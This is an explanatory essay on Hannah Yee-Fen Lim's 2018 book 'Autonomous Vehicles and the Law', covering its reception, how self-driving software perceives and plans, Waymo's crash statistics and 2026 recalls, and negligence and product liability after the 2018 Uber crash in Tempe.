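# Hannah Yee-Fen Lim's "Autonomous Vehicles and the Law" (2018)

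## The book, its author and its reception

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Law: Technology, Algorithms and Ethics* is Hannah Yee-Fen Lim's short book on self-driving cars and the law that applies when they crash. Lim is an associate professor at Nanyang Business School in Singapore and has degrees in computer science and law. Edward Elgar, an academic publisher, published the book in December 2018. An autonomous vehicle is one whose computer system drives for at least part of a journey. Lim wanted to explain to lawyers how such a system works before asking how negligence law should apply to it and what regulators should do about it.

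Lim was writing against considerable enthusiasm for autonomous vehicles. Daniel Seng's review *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* (2019) opens with the promises of the time, such as fewer road deaths and less congestion, and press stories about Teslas that had saved inattentive drivers or taken incapacitated ones to hospital. Seng adds that the accidents had received less attention.

### The author

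Lim took a science degree with a computer science major at the University of Sydney in 1991, a law degree there in 1993, and a research Master of Laws in 1998 with a thesis on copyright infringement and the companies that carry content. In her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) she mentions a student project that seems to anticipate the book. Under Ross Quinlan, a pioneer of machine learning, she worked on artificial intelligence for public transport in Prolog, a logic programming language. For two years she ran the computer systems of Sydney's law library and worked part-time as a software engineer in the law faculty. She taught law at several Australian universities, moved to Singapore in 2007 and has held her post at Nanyang since 2011.

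Lim's reputation rests mostly on internet law. She wrote a textbook on cyberspace law for Oxford University Press in 2002, and by her own account, the High Court of Australia in a 2012 case followed her research on internet providers' liability for copyright infringement. None of the 48 entries she lists under journal papers has a vehicle in its title. When she began writing about cars, she was a lawyer who could read code but had no long record in road traffic law.

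### The main hypothesis

Veronika Žolnerčíková's review *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* (2019) gives the fullest account of the argument. According to Žolnerčíková, Lim's main hypothesis is that autonomous vehicles are not as safe as their manufacturers tend to claim and that much of the legal literature about them rests on misconceptions. The most important of these to Lim is that the cars are a brand-new technology. She sees them as computer programs, which lawyers can think about within their existing framework for such programs. Some of the cars' functions already exist in ordinary cars, and those functions have limits. Lim thinks the exaggerations began in the popular press and spread into academic writing, and she calls the public excitement hype.

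The two halves of this are best considered separately, because one could be wrong without the other. The half about safety concerns the state of the technology at a particular date, and Lim used literature published before 26 May 2018. She concludes that the technology was not yet ready for full operation, and that neither statistics nor science proved it would be safer than existing traffic. This is a fairly modest claim. The lack of proof that a car is safer than a human driver doesn't mean it is more dangerous, and better data could settle the matter either way.

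The half about legal writing does not depend on crash figures in the same way. If a self-driving car is a program, a lawyer can ask ordinary questions about it, such as what its makers designed it to handle and how they tested it, and does not have to start by assuming that no existing law fits. Those questions would still make sense for a very safe car.

### Driver assistance, autonomy and fault

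The word "self-driving" causes much of the confusion about autonomous vehicles. A driver assistance system, of which Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example, steers or brakes while a human must keep watching the road. Full autonomy means nobody has to watch. SAE International, a standards body, classifies automation on a scale of five levels. James Goudkamp explains the scale in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, although he considers it "arguably seriously deficient". At Levels 1 and 2, the car supports a human driver, for example with cruise control or a warning when it leaves its lane. A Level 3 car drives itself but may require the human to take over in certain circumstances. A Level 4 car can signal for help but keeps driving if nobody responds, and a Level 5 car needs no human control.

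For a court, a car's level of automation matters less than who was responsible for watching the road. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Goudkamp analyses, uses a test of this kind, under which a vehicle is driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. Someone who answers emails behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is neglecting a duty, but doing so in a Level 4 car while it is driving itself is using the car as its makers intended.

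It is easy to confuse driver assistance with autonomous driving. Seng, a sympathetic reader of Lim, writes of "self-driving Tesla vehicles" on retail sale, though Autopilot was driver assistance. Žolnerčíková likewise groups crashes of Tesla's Model S and Model X with Uber's as accidents of autonomous vehicles. The distinction matters when reading the book because Lim draws much of her material from those accidents, which date from 2016 to 2018. A court can examine the conduct of a driver who should have been watching and was not, but it may have no driver to examine if the car was meant to drive itself.

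The legal terms are much older than the technology. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, and the standard of care is the level of care the law requires. Suppose a driver glances at her phone, brakes too late and knocks down a cyclist, who sues her in negligence. The court compares her driving with that of a reasonably competent motorist, finds that it fell short, and orders her to pay, though in practice her insurer pays.

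Now suppose she was watching the road and braked in good time, but the brakes failed because a part left the factory cracked. Her driving met the standard, so the cyclist turns to the manufacturer. If he sues in negligence, he has to show that the manufacturer was careless, perhaps because it skipped an inspection that a reasonable manufacturer would have carried out. Under strict product liability, he has to show only that the part was defective and that the defect caused his injury, however careful the manufacturer was.

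In practice the standard for human drivers is harsher than the word "reasonable" suggests. Goudkamp describes how courts across the common law world raised it until drivers were liable almost regardless of fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, which a learner cannot meet. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah called this tendency "stretching" the law. He attributed it partly to judges' sympathy for injured people and partly to their knowledge that insurers would pay. In 1984 the New South Wales Law Reform Commission conceded that relatively few motorists would be liable if courts stringently applied the standards of the ordinary road user.

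Asking what standard of care an autonomous vehicle should meet means starting from a human benchmark that most human drivers miss. It is also unclear who should be held to that standard when nobody is driving. Lim considers the car's physical components and its software separately. She finds standards that a court can verify for the physical components, but none for the software.

### What the reviewers made of it

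The book is organised around that division. The table of contents on Edward Elgar's page for *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* lists an introduction, a chapter on how the vehicles function, and then "Verifiable Standards of Care" and "Software: Difficult to verify standards of care". The fifth chapter covers regulators and the sixth covers ethics, followed by a few closing pages titled "For a smoother ride …". The book has 147 pages.

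The two reviewers do not quite agree about what kind of book this is. Seng, who teaches law at the National University of Singapore and wrote for the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, places it within tort law, the branch of law under which people claim compensation for injuries, and regards the technical chapters as its great advantage over a journal article. Žolnerčíková, who was a doctoral candidate at Masaryk University in Brno and wrote for that university's journal of law and technology, counts only the fifth and sixth chapters as legal and ethical. Those chapters occupy pages 99 to 132, about a quarter of the text. She treats the others as technical and mainly descriptive, including the two with "standards of care" in their titles. Seng's reading seems closer to Lim's purpose, because the technical explanations also include legal analysis. As Žolnerčíková notes, Lim gives her opinion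 on who breached the standard of care in each crash.

Seng and Žolnerčíková both recommend the book. Seng calls it "a compact but thought-provoking read" and expects the technical chapters to serve academics and practitioners as a primer on AI. He would have liked more on insurance, criminal liability and the firms that develop the driving systems, and he doubts Lim's view that more sensors and more data are the way to meet the standard of care. Žolnerčíková thinks Lim did "a great job", above all on the technical side. She considers the third chapter the most crucial and the fourth a must-read. She criticises only the parts on regulation and ethics, where she could not tell why Lim had picked some countries and documents and left out others. She suspects the short format left too little room for explanation.

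Both reviewers work in law faculties, and they praise the technical chapters mostly because a lawyer can follow them, which was Lim's aim. Their praise is better evidence that she achieved this than that an engineer would accept every page. The one substantial technical objection, about sensors and data, comes from a law professor. A third review, P. Terzis's *Book Review* (2019), appeared in the *Journal of Information Rights, Policy and Practice*.

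Edward Elgar's page for the book also carries endorsements, which the publisher prints to sell it. Teresa Scassa of the University of Ottawa praises Lim's "thoughtful and tech-savvy application of negligence principles". Dan Hunter of Swinburne Law School in Australia calls the book "a clear how-to guide" to regulating autonomous vehicles. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Žolnerčíková, who found the framing of the legal and ethical part "very confusing". Hunter also expects autonomous vehicles to be driving on public roads at speed "within a few years", whereas Lim thought the excitement about them overdone.

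### Was it the first?

Lim's biography on the Nanyang Technological University website describes the book as "the first scholarly book published in the world" on the technology of AI, autonomous vehicles and the law. Seng more cautiously calls it "one of the first books in academic literature" to put the discussion of autonomous vehicles squarely within tort law, a narrower field.

Earlier books exist. The London barrister Alex Glassbrook published *The Law of Driverless Cars: An Introduction* in 2017. His publisher calls it the first British book on the subject in its description of a later book, Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan's *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (2019). Glassbrook is a practitioner, so his 2017 book may not count as "scholarly". *Autonomous Driving: Technical, Legal and Social Aspects*, a volume by Markus Maurer and colleagues that the academic publisher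 Springer brought out in 2016, does count. Žolnerčíková recommends it to Lim's readers for a broader view, and its title mentions both the technology and the law.

The claim that the book was the first in the world therefore holds only on a narrow reading, perhaps as the first by a single scholar to combine an explanation of machine learning (building software by fitting it to example data instead of writing every rule by hand) with an analysis of negligence. Seng's wording is safer. Lim was still early, and others soon followed. By July 2019, the Society for Computers and Law's *Book Review* (2019) was recommending *The Law and Autonomous Vehicles*, written jointly by practitioners and academics, and predicting that it would become a fixture of practitioners' libraries.

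### After publication

NTU's *Assoc Prof Hannah Lim launches new book on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that Andrew Phang, a judge of Singapore's highest court, launched the book there on 29 January 2019. Lim then joined a panel with Lam Wee Shann, chief innovation and technology officer of the Land Transport Authority, and Jonathan Ng, president of Asia Mobility Industries. They discussed the use and future of autonomous vehicles in Singapore, according to *Associate Prof Hannah Lim on autonomous vehicles* (2019) from CAIDG, a research centre at Singapore Management University that helped to organise the launch.

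The book's influence on later writing is less evident. Goudkamp names half a dozen academic treatments of the British Act of 2018, including *The Law and Autonomous Vehicles*, but not Lim's book. This omission is not a serious criticism, since she had stopped gathering literature while the bill was still before Parliament. But Lim also records no citation of the book by courts or law reform bodies, though she carefully records their citations of her work on copyright, data protection and digital assets.

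Lim has continued to work on related questions. With Kumaralingam Amirthalingam and Gary Bell she wrote "Torts in Technology", a chapter in *Law and Technology in Singapore*, which was published in 2021 and again in 2025. The volume's editors included Phang, who had launched her book, and Goh Yihan, who had moderated the panel. Her chapter "Regulatory Compliance of AI" appeared in two editions of an Edward Elgar handbook on AI law, in 2022 and 2025. From 2022 to 2025 she was co-principal investigator of ATTAIN*SG, a project on public trust in the AI of autonomous vehicles in Singapore, which had a grant of just under 500,000 Singapore dollars. As of May 2025, Lim had listed no second edition of the book.

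## How self-driving systems work and where the book finds their limits

If a self-driving car is a computer program, as Lim argues, a lawyer needs to know what the program does. According to Seng, Lim starts with the sensors, then explains how machine learning algorithms work and how developers train and deploy them. The following example traces a single driving decision in much the same order. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 60 miles an hour on a freeway at night, and a road crew has closed its lane ahead with a row of cones. The car has to move over or stop before it reaches them.

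### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras, radar and lidar gather data at the same time. Cameras record colour and shape, so they can pick up the orange of a cone or the words on a sign, but darkness and glare degrade the picture, and the software has to infer distances from it. Radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves. It works in rain and fog but gives a coarse outline, and it is hard to distinguish the echo of a stationary object from that of a bridge or a signpost. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that hits a cone 60 metres away returns after 0.4 millionths of a second, and many thousands of pulses build a three-dimensional picture of the road. Heavy rain, fog or dirt on the sensor can spoil that picture.

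Next, the software works out where the car is. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane, so the software matches the sensor data against a high-definition map, which records lanes, kerbs, signs and other fixed features in detail. But the map describes the road as it was when someone surveyed it, so here it shows an open lane where the cones now stand. Knutsson notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* how quickly lanes, cones and signs can change in construction zones.

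The software then sorts the data into objects, such as cones, a truck or a worker. It could identify every cone correctly and still miss that together they close a lane. In April 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo attributes these incidents to a failure to recognise the signs.

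After classifying the objects, the software predicts where each will be over the next few seconds, for instance whether the truck in the next lane will leave room. It also has to allow for people the sensors can no longer detect. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

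The planning software compares possible paths and scores them for safety, legality and progress. Even when a car perceives its surroundings correctly, bad scoring can make it choose the wrong path. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to Waymo's filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

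Finally, the control system turns the chosen path into steering and braking. At 60 miles an hour the car covers 27 metres a second, so a half-second delay in the earlier steps adds about 13 metres to the stopping distance, and a wet road lengthens it further. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a later pass can correct an earlier mistake if there is enough road left.

### Rules, learning and rare situations

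Developers can write some of this software as rules that an engineer can read and test, such as "If the light is red, stop before the line." But nobody can write a rule that picks out a cone from the pixels of a camera image in every light, whether the cone is upright, flattened or half hidden. Developers use machine learning for that. People label the cones in a large set of images, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels, so no line of the finished program defines a cone. Many systems combine trained models with written rules, and some developers now train a single model to handle most of the steps from sensor data to steering.

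Žolnerčíková reports that Lim also distinguishes automatic functions from autonomous ones in the chapter on software. In ordinary engineering usage, an automatic function gives a fixed response to a defined trigger, as an airbag does when a car suddenly decelerates. An autonomous function selects a response to a situation that its designers could describe only in general terms. A tester can reproduce the airbag's trigger and check the result, but can't reproduce every arrangement of cones, traffic and weather. This helps explain the two gaps Lim finds in the standards for software, one about which technology developers should use to build it and the other about the datasets it learns from.

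Those datasets always leave edge cases, rare situations that the system's designers or training data did not cover. Suppose that a particular situation turns up at random, on average once in 10 million miles. A developer who has recorded 10 million miles of driving has a 37% chance of having no example of it. Doubling the data cuts that chance to 14%, but there are so many different rare situations that any dataset will miss some. A fleet that then drives 270 million miles would encounter the situation in this example about 27 times.

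Waymo responds to this worry on its safety data page. It argues that many challenging situations happen regularly at its scale, and that its cars' crash rates would not be so far below those of human drivers if the cars could not handle them. This is a good argument for situations like Waymo's own example, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It is weaker for rare situations, because the average crash rate can stay low even if the cars get one of them wrong nearly every time. Cars that share software can also repeat the same mistake, as seven of them did in one day in May, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately.

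### More sensors, more maps, more data

According to Seng, Lim argues that meeting the standard of care requires more sensors, more kinds of sensors, greater use of high-definition maps, and more training data. Seng objects that extra devices and information also add noise, meaning unwanted or unexplained variability. He argues that this noise degrades the useful data and makes it harder to calculate probabilities and combine the inputs.

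Whether Seng is right depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. Suppose two lidars measure the distance to the same cone, with independent errors that are typically 10 centimetres for the first and 20 for the second. If the software takes a simple average, the typical error is about 11 centimetres, which is worse than using the first lidar alone, so Seng is right in this case. If the software instead gives the first lidar four times the weight, because its squared error is a quarter as large, the typical error falls to about 9 centimetres. So even a poor sensor helps if the software has a good estimate of its error and the sensors' errors are independent. Two identical lidars may both fail in fog, which is a reason to prefer Lim's "different" sensors to more of the same.

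Developers disagree about how many sensors a car needs. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, but it reduced the number of cameras from 29 in its fifth-generation system to 13 in its sixth.

Seng's own example is harder because the sensors give conflicting readings about whether anything is there. A second lidar detects a distant object that the software cannot classify, while the main lidar and the map show nothing ahead. Should the car drive on, slow down, stop or ask a human to intervene?

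The map is little help here because it records permanent features and would not show a mattress that fell off a truck ten minutes ago. The car has to judge how far to trust each lidar. As an invented example, suppose there is an obstacle at such a spot one time in 10,000. The second lidar detects 90% of real obstacles at this range and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. The main lidar misses 20% of real obstacles and rarely gives false alarms. If their errors are independent and only the second lidar reports an obstacle, the probability that it is real is just under 2%.

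Driving on could be the wrong choice even though the object is probably not there. A false alarm causes a needless stop and some risk of being hit from behind, while a miss could kill someone. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is there exceeds about 0.1%, and 2% is far above that. But if a heavy truck is following closely, hard braking is itself dangerous, and a miss might be only 20 times as bad. The threshold then rises to nearly 5%, and the car should not brake hard. Slowing gently does little harm in either case and gives both lidars time to scan again from closer up, so it is usually the sensible first response.

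Without the second lidar, the car would have had no warning, so the example supports adding a second lidar more strongly than Seng allows. But his objection becomes strong again when the false alarms add up. If the lidar checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, it gives one every 100 seconds, and a car that slowed for each of them would be dangerous. Waiting for two detections in a row would cut this to about one every 28 hours, but only if the false alarms are independent, and they may not be, because a cloud of steam can last for many checks.

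The value of extra sensors therefore depends on the software that weighs their readings, and Lim finds no software standard that a court can verify. This is a problem for her remedy, because a court can count a car's lidars but would struggle to establish that the software gave each one the right weight.

Something close to Seng's dilemma occurred on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but continued at reduced speed into a section that proved impassable. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another sensor would probably have added little, because the car had already detected the danger. As an interim remedy, however, Waymo changed its maps and added weather-related controls to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding.

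### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

When Lim concluded in 2018 that neither statistics nor science proved the cars safer, there was very little driverless mileage to judge by. Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

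| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal regulators require, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties, and Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74% fewer injury crashes.

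The comparison group is every human driver in the area, including drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. That is the right group for estimating how Waymo's cars affect current road safety. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher comparison, but Waymo says the mileage data for them don't exist. The age of the human-driven cars seems to explain little of the difference in safety, because in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

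The improvement also varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash that Waymo lists. Needless braking would cause front-to-rear crashes, but the published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind.

Waymo produced this analysis and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, and includes no appreciable snow. Analysts also caution that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths would need to drive at least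 250 million miles before luck became an unlikely explanation, and any death would raise that figure.

An outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, and they counted only 64 that qualified. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, on a small sample. The researchers also relied on Waymo for the mileage. Its competitors do not publish theirs, so no one can calculate their crash rates.

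The statistics that Lim found lacking now exist for Waymo's cars on city streets, and they favour the cars by a wide margin. They are not evidence about other companies' cars, or about Waymo's on freeways.

### Closed lanes and the recalls of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* After the incursions of April and May 2026, it restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The company's filing describes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Every affected car had the update by 29 June.

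The problem came back in October. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo, which called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series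 Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and that it has given no timetable.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for police hand signals, and Waymo had completed the fix on 6 November. The other was for closed freeway lanes and had no finished fix by the end of the month. Rivers describes the interim remedy as keeping the cars off freeways.

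This is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not raise its injury rate even if the comparison included freeways. A car that drives at speed past a road crew without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics, even though it endangered the crew. Regulators have to count such near misses as well, and the record on near misses is closer to what one would expect from Lim's account of the software's limits.

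School buses are a more ordinary case. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had already received updated software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Waymo knew about this problem and had already tried to correct it, whereas more training data is supposed to help with situations that developers have not yet met.

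## Who is at fault after a crash

Lim's division between physical parts and software matters most after a crash, when an injured person has to prove that a particular party was careless.

### What a court can check

Lim's standards for physical components are verifiable in the sense that a court can check whether a part met them. One example is the lidar on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that the lidar had a range of more than 100 metres and that Uber had recalibrated the car's sensors five days before the crash. An engineer can bench-test such a unit and compare its range with the specification. If the range had dropped to 40 metres and nobody had tested the unit for a year, the court would have both a benchmark and a failure to meet it.

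If the lidar works perfectly but the software mistakes a pedestrian for a parked car, the mistake alone does little to show that the developer was careless, because even careful developers produce software that sometimes errs. The claimant has to show that a reasonable developer would have built the software differently or trained it on better data, and Lim found no settled standard for either. If the claimant's expert says a training set should contain 100,000 images of pedestrians at night and the developer's expert says 10,000 is normal, the court has no rule for choosing between them. The developer holds most of the evidence, and the claimant bears the burden of proof, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

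A negligence claim can succeed without a written standard. Courts have long judged surgeons and engineers on expert evidence about what competent colleagues do. Lim's point is stronger as a claim that negligence is difficult and expensive to prove. The law professor Gary Marchant, in *Swords and Shields* (2025), likewise expects judges and jurors without technical training to struggle with many of these cases.

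### The crashes of 2016 to 2018

Lim examines crashes of Tesla's Model S and Model X and of Uber's test car, using standards of care from Britain, the United States and Australia. Žolnerčíková reports that Lim distinguishes between failures of the sensors, the car as a whole and the driving software. Žolnerčíková doesn't repeat Lim's conclusions about who was in breach, but Seng notes that Lim concentrates on the manufacturer's potential liability.

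In the best-known Model S crash of the period, near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a car with Autopilot on drove under the trailer of a truck turning across the road, killing the car's driver. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It also found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. So the car would still have hit the trailer even if every sensor had met its specification. To judge Tesla's care, it is more useful to ask whether the company should have let drivers use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic.

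In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane at a highway exit in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier, killing a driver who had a game running on his phone. Here too, the driver was supposed to watch the road, and the manufacturer could have done more to make sure he did. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. A court can check whether a car has such a feature much more easily than whether a model had enough training data.

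### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched several times between the two before settling on a bicycle, apart from a brief return to "unknown". It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's design also did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not detect an emergency until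 1.2 seconds before impact.

Whether the car had room to stop depends on its speed and how hard it could brake. A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Police tests showed that this car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9.0 m/s², on that road. At first detection it was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 m/s, so it needed 19.8²/(2 × 9.0), or about 22 metres. Uber had limited its software to braking at 7 m/s², which raises the distance to 28 metres.

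| Time before impact | Speed | Distance left | Needed at 0.92 g | Needed at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s (first detection) | 44.3 mph | 107 m | 22 m | 28 m |
| 3.9 s (car leaves a curve) | 44.8 mph | 74 m | 22 m | 29 m |
| 1.2 s (emergency recognised) | 43.2 mph | about 22 m | 21 m | 27 m |

The last distance is an estimate from the speeds in the car's log. So for about four seconds, the car had room to stop even within Uber's limit. At 1.2 seconds, full braking would in theory have been just enough, but real brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force.

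When avoiding a collision required harder braking than its limits allowed, Uber's software waited one second in case it was a false alarm or the operator reacted. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften it. In this crash, it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had also prevented braking from increasing faster than 5 m/s² per second, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

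The system reported no sensor faults, so the Tempe crash was a software failure, the kind Lim considers hard to judge. But much of this failure is easy to judge, because it came from engineers' decisions to discard the tracking history, to delay emergency braking and not to brake hard when that would only soften a crash. A court can understand each decision and ask whether it was reasonable. The system's unstable classification of Herzberg is harder to judge, since it presumably came from a trained model and nobody decided that she should be classified as a vehicle. Lim's distinction between hardware and software therefore seems slightly misplaced, and a distinction between what engineers decided and what training produced would fit Tempe better.

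A claimant could also have used ordinary evidence of negligence that didn't depend on the code. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. Its cars had driven the route some 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

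### What changed between May 2018 and the final report

Fortune (2018) covered the Board's preliminary findings on 24 May 2018, two days before Lim's cut-off for literature. The final report came out a year after her book, so she could not have used it.

The timings barely changed. According to NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, the car was travelling at 43 mph, and its system first detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and identified an emergency at 1.3 seconds. Uber explained that it had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour. The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display, which was part of her job, and had not been using either of her phones. The place where the pedestrian crossed was not directly lit. On those facts, Uber seemed mainly at fault and the operator rather unlucky.

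The final report was much worse for the operator. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down towards where she kept it for 34% of the time the car was moving. When police re-created the scene at night, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

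The report was also worse for Uber, since it revealed the discarded tracking history and the poor supervision. The NTSB listed the company's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

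These are findings about cause, and US law bars the Board's conclusions from civil claims for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks, so no civil court decided who had been negligent. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### Manufacturer or developer?

Seng complains that developers and their subcontractors "only appear like hitch-hikers" in the book, although they combine the sensors, maps and safety systems with the car. This objection matters a great deal for the Tempe crash but little for Tesla, which builds both the car and its software.

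Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever it took control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the Volvo braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

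Someone who sued only the manufacturer would therefore have sued the company whose safety system might have saved Herzberg. Volvo was partly involved, because it had enabled Uber to build the test car so that Volvo's braking would switch off. The two companies considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. They solved both problems after the crash, and Volvo's braking stayed on when Uber resumed testing in December 2018. That suggests they could have done it earlier, and it makes Uber the natural defendant. Seng's objection is more important now, because Waymo also installs its system in cars that other companies build.

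### What strict product liability adds

A claimant who turns to strict product liability to get around these difficulties still has to prove a defect. According to Seng, Lim discusses the scope and limitations of this kind of liability.

Marchant explains that US states use two tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, the court asks whether a reasonably available alternative design would have prevented the accident or made it less severe. Under the consumer expectation test, it asks what level of safety the public would expect a reasonable manufacturer to provide. Marchant points out that both tests depend on what is reasonable. A claimant who blames a trained model has to show that a better one was available, which is nearly as hard as showing that the developer was careless.

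Tempe would have been an easier case on this point, since leaving Volvo's braking on was an obvious alternative design. But strict liability normally falls on those who sell or supply a product, and Uber was running its own prototype, so Herzberg's family would probably have had to sue Uber for negligence instead.

### Standards for driving software

Lim's observation that software had no settled standard is less true now than it was in 2018. Marchant describes several voluntary standards, three of which bear directly on Tempe:

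- ISO 21448 deals with dangerous situations in which no component has failed.
- UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a written safety case. The developer has to identify the hazards, argue that the car handles them and support the argument with evidence such as test results.
- IEEE 2846 sets out the minimum assumptions that a developer should make about how other road users may foreseeably behave.

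A developer following UL 4600 would have had to explain in writing why its car was safe around people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber could hardly have done so in March 2018. A claimant could then have pointed to the missing or inadequate explanation without analysing the trained model.

Marchant argues that courts should give some weight to such standards, in favour of developers that comply and against those that don't. Most American courts already treat other industries' voluntary standards this way, in both strict liability and negligence cases. Pennsylvania is an exception, because its Supreme Court does not let manufacturers use compliance as a defence in strict liability. Compliance rarely settles a case, but it often protects a company from punitive damages, which punish reckless conduct rather than compensate the victim.

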